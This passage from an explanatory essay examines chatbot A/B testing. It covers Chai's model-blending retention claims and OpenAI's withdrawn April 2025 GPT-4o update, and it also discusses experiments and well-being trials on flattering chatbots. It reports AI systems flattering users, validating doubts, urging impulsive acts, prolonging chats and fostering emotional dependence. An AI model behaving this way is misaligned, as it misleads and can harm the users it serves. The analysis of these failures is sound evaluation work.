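where k is the day, R(1) is retention on day 1 and β is negative. If R(1) is 40% and β is −0.5, retention is 20% on day 4, 10% on day 16 and 8% on day 25. Dividing one arm's curve by the control arm's and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

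log (retention ratio on day k) = Δζ + Δβ × log k

Here Δζ is the arm's head start on day 1, and Δβ measures how much more slowly it loses users than the control arm. The engagement curves have the same form, with Δα as the head start and Δγ as the slope. The fit uses all thirty days, so it depends less on the choice of a single day. But it assumes that the power law is right, and the fitted numbers need margins of error, which Lu and colleagues don't give.

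The printed numbers can't be in the units the formula requires. On day 20, the formula gives 1.7 + 2.1 × log 20 for the blend, which makes its engagement about 3,000 times Pygmalion's with natural logarithms and about 27,000 times with base 10. Even if Pygmalion's users had averaged only one minute a day, the blend's users would have needed to average 50 hours a day to reach the lower figure. The researchers may have multiplied the values by a constant without saying so.

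Retention can still be checked, because a constant that applies to both columns cancels out when two arms are compared. Vicuna has a Δζ of −0.4 and a Δβ of 0.9, and the blend has 0.2 and 0.5. Vicuna therefore starts lower but loses users more slowly, and at some point it overtakes the blend. In a footnote, Lu and colleagues estimate that this would take around a year. Writing x for log k, the curves meet where

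−0.4 + 0.9x = 0.2 + 0.5x

so x = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. With natural logarithms, k is e^1.5, a little over four days. With base 10, it is 10^1.5, or about 32 days.

The footnote is wrong even allowing for rounding to one decimal place. The gap of 0.6 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and the gap of 0.4 anything from 0.3 to 0.5, so the crossing falls between day 3 and day 10 with natural logarithms, and between day 10 and day 215 with base 10.

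Natural logarithms also conflict with the paper's own results, since they would put Vicuna ahead long before day 20, when Lu and colleagues report that the blend was winning on retention. Base 10 fits that report, but the blend's lead over Vicuna then shrinks quickly, from 0.6 on the logarithmic scale on day 1 to 0.08 on day 20 and 0.01 on day 30. The blend therefore has a small retention lead over one of its own components if the chart shows day 20, and almost none if it shows day 30. If the trend continued, Vicuna alone would have kept users better from the second month on, but the test stopped at thirty days.

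### The strongest claim the data allow

In 2023, Chai tested a chatbot on new users of its app. The chatbot switched at random among three small models, all tuned on conversations and filtered by a reward model. After about three weeks, it had higher measured engagement than any of those models alone, and higher than GPT-3.5 as Chai had set it up. Its measured retention was also higher on day 20, but its lead over Vicuna was probably shrinking, and chance could explain some or all of the retention gaps.

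The engagement result is the more believable of the two because the gap is much larger than the differences among the components. Only a large error in the data or an overlooked difference between the arms could remove it completely. This may have been enough for Chai to use the blend, since it was cheap to run and the company could go back at any time. But it doesn't show that small models can replace large ones, because the test never varied size alone.

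### Other apps, other users

Random assignment makes the arms comparable with each other, but it doesn't make the app's users similar to those of other apps. Chai's users had particular tastes, according to Beauchamp's account of its early days. He built a news bot and a recipe bot, and almost nobody used them. Then his sister built a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users who spent an average of 20 minutes on it. He concluded that people came for the conversation itself rather than for information.

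The effect of a new version in any population is the average of its effects on the different kinds of user, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall effect = sum over groups of (share of users × effect in that group)

Suppose blending raises day-30 retention by 2 percentage points among people who role-play and lowers it by 1 point among people who ask factual questions. On an app where 90% of users role-play and the rest ask factual questions, the overall effect is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1, a gain of 1.7 points. On an assistant where only 20% role-play, the effect is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1, a loss of 0.4 points. The same chatbot would win an A/B test on the app and lose one on the assistant, and both results would be correct because the two products have different mixes of users.

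A company can use this formula to apply a result to its own users only if the original test measured the effect in each group. Reweighting can't account for people who are missing from the test. For example, someone who wants help with a tax return has little reason to open Chai. Switching models could frustrate that person if one model's advice contradicts advice from another two messages earlier, but in a story the same kind of switch may be a welcome surprise.

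Other signs also suggest that the two kinds of product reward different replies. Beauchamp says he could make any model 20% funnier to Chai's users just by training it to swear, which a company selling a homework helper would consider a fault. Chai has advertised that its users have 30% more sessions than ChatGPT's users. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two apps, so the comparison mostly shows that different people chose them for different purposes.

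Beauchamp also argues the opposite, that people's tastes are closely correlated. One person might find a reply very funny and another only fairly funny, but one seldom loves what the other finds dull, so choosing a model for the average user works well. If he is right, a result from some of Chai's users should carry over to the rest. But these people all chose the same entertainment app, and their agreement about jokes is weak evidence about users who want a correct answer.

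### Later models and follow-ups

When the paper appeared, GPT-3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model, as GPT-4 had been out for ten months. Blending is harder to justify when one model is much better than the others, because each reply from a weaker model then lowers quality more. Three weak models of about equal quality are therefore a favourable case for blending.

A programming test with newer models gives some support to the idea. SWE-bench (2025) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 alternate steps within the same task, on a benchmark where models repair faults in real software. Together they solved 333 of 500 tasks (66.6%), more than either solved alone. Mixtures with Gemini 2.5 Pro brought no particular gain. The standard error of a score on 500 tasks is about 2 points, so a narrow lead could be luck. The tasks also have right answers, unlike casual chat. Still, the test suggests that the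 benefit depends on which models are in the mixture.

Most of the other follow-ups come from Chai itself. A few days after the paper, Chai (2024) reported in a white paper that a mixture of 7-billion-parameter models had raised day-30 engagement by 68% over GPT-3.5. That figure combines a 20% gain for Chai's in-house models over GPT-3.5 with a further 40% gain for the mixture over the in-house models (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68). The gains built up over several months, and the white paper gives no margin of error for either. It also calls engagement "inherently a noisy metric" because changes to the app affect it. Such changes cancel out when the arms run at the same time, so the remark suggests that these arms may not have.

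Lu and colleagues had proposed improving the blend with a classifier that would choose the best model for each message. According to Beauchamp, choosing a model for each request was expensive and brought little improvement, while a random split had a strong effect from the start. By then, Chai was no longer judging most models by thirty-day retention. It had users compare two replies side by side, and could produce a ranking from about 5,000 replies in roughly three hours. His later experience with blending may therefore rest mainly on these votes.

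Chai has since moved towards the kind of large single model that its paper offered to replace. In May 2025, Chai's *AI Lab in Palo Alto Trains 32B Model For Social Interactions* (2025) presented a model with 32 billion parameters, more than the original three models' combined 25 billion, as the successor to blending. The press release reports no A/B test of the new model against a blend. Chai's news page credits blending with a 30% improvement in retention, without naming the comparison, and lists recent training work on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Better hardware, more money or other factors may explain the change.

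### Questions for any reported win

- Did chance decide which users got which version, and did both versions run at the same time?
- Which exact model lost, and did it get the same tuning, filtering and instructions as the winner?
- How many users were in each arm, and is the number the same everywhere in the report?
- Did the team choose the metric and the day before it saw the data?
- How wide is the confidence interval? If there is none, do the published counts allow a reader to calculate one?
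- Do the metrics measure separate things, or does a gain in one automatically raise another?
- Did both versions reply equally fast?
- Do the numbers in the tables lead to the conclusions in the text?
- Do the users in the test want the same things from a chatbot as the people to whom the claim is applied?
- Has anyone repeated the comparison with new users, and did the company keep using the winner?

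## Deciding on launch: what users' preference does and does not show

A company can run an A/B test without any of these mistakes and still launch a worse chatbot, because users may prefer a version that serves them badly. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after a live test had gone well, and withdrew it within days.

### OpenAI's review and the April 2025 update

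OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its developers test many small changes to training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single candidate model. During training, they reward the model for replies that do well on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

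A candidate then went through four reviews. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, the team ran an A/B test with a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage.

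The April candidate did well in offline tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process didn't measure sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' impression and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before every conversation. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides the flattery, OpenAI lists worse faults: the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

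### The version called HH

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about that year. They report that engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version called HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

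The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had identified the problem before launch but had no way to measure it.

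The live test was also a poor check on this update because it measured much of what the training had rewarded. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People involved in the training told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had also learned from users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. The Journal's report, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, adds that early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. When Meta over-trained its twelfth version against a reward model, live users provided an independent check. At OpenAI, users' approval was already part of the training target, so the live test was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to seek it.

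An A/B test also compares the new version only with the current one. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which was presumably the control arm. GG was itself one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the new version was only modestly more flattering than GG, the test would have shown a small difference, however sycophantic GG already was.

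### Changes that look good one at a time

The update combined better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The reporters heard that the developers had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, which is a simpler explanation but compatible with OpenAI's.

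Changes that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. Suppose training compares an honest reply with a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest reply 3 points higher, and each of three new signals scores the flattering reply 1.2 points higher. The honest reply still leads by 1.8 points with one new signal and by 0.6 with two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.6, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. A team that tested each signal separately would miss this, because the honest reply would lead in every test.

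Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions, and testing every combination of ten takes 1,024. Testing the final model is more practical. OpenAI did this, but its tests had no metric for the fault that had appeared.

### The argument that A/B tests select for retention

In April the flattery came from training, and the live test merely failed to stop it. Some critics go further and argue that the tests themselves push chatbots towards keeping users rather than helping them. The argument has four premises:

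1. Companies launch the versions that do best in A/B tests.
2. "Best" mostly means more use, more approval or more frequent return, because these are easier to measure than help and closer to revenue.
3. A chatbot can raise all of these without being more helpful. It can agree with the user, add a question after it has already answered, hide that it doesn't know something so that the user doesn't try a rival, or encourage emotional attachment.
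4. Updates change such habits by accident. One altered line in a system prompt affects every reply, so candidates will differ in how much they flatter even if nobody meant them to.

If all four hold, and a company keeps the winning version from each test, its chatbot will pick up these habits over many rounds, even if nobody at the company wants a clingy chatbot.

HH supports the first two premises. The Times reports that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and that performance metrics decided the launch. An example of the third is a model reply that OpenAI published that October for users who say they prefer talking to an AI. The reply encourages human contact, then asks what makes these conversations feel easier or better than talking to people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* objected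 that this invites a compliment and prolongs the chat. (The columnist discloses that his partner works at a competitor, Anthropic.) In a test that counted messages, ending with that question would raise the reply's score.

The most common reply is that people return to useful tools. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, makes this case. The company watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is surely true of much of the returning. But a test measures a change, and the question is what drives the differences between candidate versions. Write the true lift in retention as h + s, where h comes from better help and s from flattery and similar habits. If the two vary independently around zero among the candidates, with standard deviations σ_h and σ_s and a bell-curve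 distribution, then a version with lift L owes to flattery, on average,

L × σ_s² / (σ_h² + σ_s²)

If help varies by 2 points between versions (σ_h = 2) and flattery by 1, flattery would account for only 0.6 points of a 3% lift. If the easy improvements in helpfulness have run out and σ_h has shrunk to 0.5, flattery would account for 2.4 points. The reply is therefore stronger for a product that is improving quickly than for a mature one. No company has published the numbers needed to tell which case ChatGPT is closer to.

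Another reply is that A/B tests pass very little information to the model. A yes-or-no launch decision carries at most one bit, and a choice among five versions carries at most about 2.3, so a company that made a hundred such choices a year would pass on fewer than 250 bits. That is far too few to teach a model subtle manipulation. This is a good reason to doubt that A/B tests alone have shaped chatbots much, but it does not apply to training on user feedback, where millions of choices a day reach the model directly and push it in the same direction as the tests.

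Companies also say they don't aim for time spent. OpenAI writes that it cares less about time or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. This rules out conversation length as a goal but not daily return, on which HH did well. Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

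### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Researchers have tested whether flattery wins approval by randomly assigning people to flattering and less flattering chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments on interpersonal advice, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and read one reply. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

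The participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they rated their intention to use the chatbot again 13% higher, or 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They trusted it 8% to 9% more. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Many did not notice the flattery and described the chatbot as fair or objective.

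The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports users' stated intentions after a single conversation, and its comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery. In the live chats, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have just disliked being scolded. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral arm, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

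In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise the objectivity of its advice. So a side-by-side preference test, of the kind OpenAI used, can favour flattery even when one alternative is neutral.

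Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of the small model GPT-5.4-mini, assigning about 50 people to each in two tasks, discussing policy questions and revising emails. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be sycophantic, one more than the other, and the last had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

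Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated neither sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary model. This may mean that ordinary models already flatter enough to please, so extra flattery adds nothing. With 50 people per version, though, the study could reliably detect only differences of more than about 0.56 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/50)), so it could easily have missed a smaller gain.

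Experiments show more consistently that removing flattery lowers users' approval than that adding it raises approval. The first finding is more awkward for a launch decision, because a company that makes its chatbot more honest should expect approval to fall. Something like this happened to OpenAI in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend, and in October Turley told staff in a message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

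### Measuring well-being directly

Whether users approve of a chatbot and return to it is weak evidence of whether it is good for them over a longer time, so some researchers have asked users about their lives instead. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran such a trial in 2024, assigning 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Participants typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to a more engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine combinations. The trial measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

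An early joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), described mixed effects of voice, but Fang and colleagues' revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The trial had about 327 people for each way of communicating, enough to detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, so large effects are unlikely but small ones are possible. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all is good or bad for people.

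The participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Random assignment can't show which, because participants decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about counting more usage as success, since the heaviest users may be doing worst.

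Comparing a chatbot with another activity tests more directly whether the chatbot does harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health, though its users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one and two weeks.

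In the longest study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either talked about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or had no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot felt better and more understood after each session than those with the neutral one, and found the conversations more helpful. But they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with real people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. The researchers attribute this partly to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as friends and family do. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

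The flattering version would have won an A/B test based on ratings after each session. The harm was not especially hard to measure. The difference of 0.19 points is about 0.2 standard deviations, and by the usual formula, detecting it takes 15.7 / 0.2², or about 390 people per arm. A large company could survey that many users every week, although those who answer may differ from those who don't.

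### Why small tests miss rare harm

A survey of a few hundred people can detect a slight change in many users but not a severe change in very few. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Several of these cases may have had nothing to do with any update, and 50 people among hundreds of millions are too few to noticeably change an average.

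OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, and the company warns that the estimates may change. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

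The sample-size formula for retention also applies to these rates. For a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%, the two variances add up to 0.0021 and the squared difference is 0.00000049, so the test needs about 34,000 users per arm. That is about 24 affected people in one arm and 47 in the other. Smaller increases need far more users:

| Current weekly rate | Rate doubles | Rate rises by half | Rate rises by a tenth |
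|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (psychosis or mania) | 34,000 | 112,000 | 2.4 million |
| 0.15% (suicidal planning, or attachment) | 16,000 | 52,000 | 1.1 million |

If the rate doubled, a test with 10,000 users per arm would have an average of seven affected people in one arm and fourteen in the other, and the difference would be significant only about a third of the time. A 10% rise would affect about 56,000 more people each week after launch, and a test of this size would almost certainly not detect it.

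The test needs more users in practice, because the company relies on software to find these conversations. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test flags more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the detector finds 80% of the affected users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. At a true rate of 0.07%, it flags 0.156% of users, and nearly two thirds of these are false alarms. If the true rate doubles, the detector flags 0.212%. Detecting that difference requires about 92,000 users per arm instead of 34,000.

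A harm that never appears in a test can still affect many people after launch. If it affects a share p of users, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. If a test arm of 10,000 users has no cases, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.03%, or 240,000 people a week on a service of ChatGPT's size.

OpenAI has enough users to run tests with millions per arm, but such a test can detect a harm only after some users have experienced it. If the new version raised the 0.07% rate by a tenth, an arm of 2.4 million users would include about 165 people who would not otherwise have shown these signs that week. This is a strong reason to look for rare harms before the live test and to use the test mainly for common ones.

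### What else to weigh before launch

Offline tests can find rare failures with relatively few conversations because testers choose the difficult cases. OpenAI graded its models on more than 1,000 challenging conversations for each kind of risk. On those about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, an October 2025 update to GPT-5 met the company's standard in 92% of cases, against 27% for the August version. About 590 conversations per version would be enough to detect a fall from 92% to 87%. The score does not measure how often such conversations occur or what happens to the people in them. Experts also disagree about the right reply, and clinicians who judged the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

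A guardrail metric for sycophancy also needs few graded replies, because flattery is common. Detecting a rise from 3% to 5% of replies takes about 1,500 graded replies per arm. About 90 per arm would usually have revealed the gap that led Slingshot AI to exclude a sycophantic version of its support chatbot. The limit should be a fixed number or be set relative to a fixed older version. If each launch may add one percentage point to its predecessor's rate, ten launches can raise the rate from 3% to 13% without breaking the rule. This may be how GG came to be the safe version to return to.

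The grader has to look for sycophancy specifically, because a general quality score can favour agreement, as users do. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On invented prompts, the model sometimes preferred the reply more likely to undermine the user's own judgement, and it did not reliably penalise such replies.

Longer follow-up provides information that a seven-day test or an offline score cannot. A company can launch to most users and keep a small random group on the old version for a few months, then compare the two groups' retention, complaints and survey answers. By then the novelty has worn off, and people have had time to regret advice they followed. But most users already have the new version while the evidence comes in, so this method suits slow, mild harms better than severe ones.

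Expert review can catch a fault that nobody has thought to measure, as it did with HH, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable such warnings are. If one update in twenty is bad, and testers flag 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones, then out of 1,000 updates they would flag 40 bad ones and 190 good ones. A flagged update would have a 17% chance of being bad. That is too low to justify an automatic veto but far too high to ignore, so a sensible rule is to delay the launch until someone has turned the complaint into a test. In April 2025 that would have meant grading a few hundred replies for flattery, and Anthropic had published a similar evaluation three years earlier.

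### Changes in company practice

OpenAI promised most of these measures in May 2025. It said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before every launch and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. That October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

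These promises constrain how the company reads a test, but commercial pressure can still shape which tests it runs and which goals it sets. In August 2025 OpenAI argued that its goals matched its users' because people who find ChatGPT helpful will subscribe for the long term. A subscriber pays the same however many messages they send. In 2026 the company began showing ads to some users. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes early results as encouraging and says the pilot is intended to widen access while preserving trust. In May the company announced an expansion to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It says that ads do not change ChatGPT's answers, but they make extra conversations more valuable to the company, because more use gives it more chances to show an ad.
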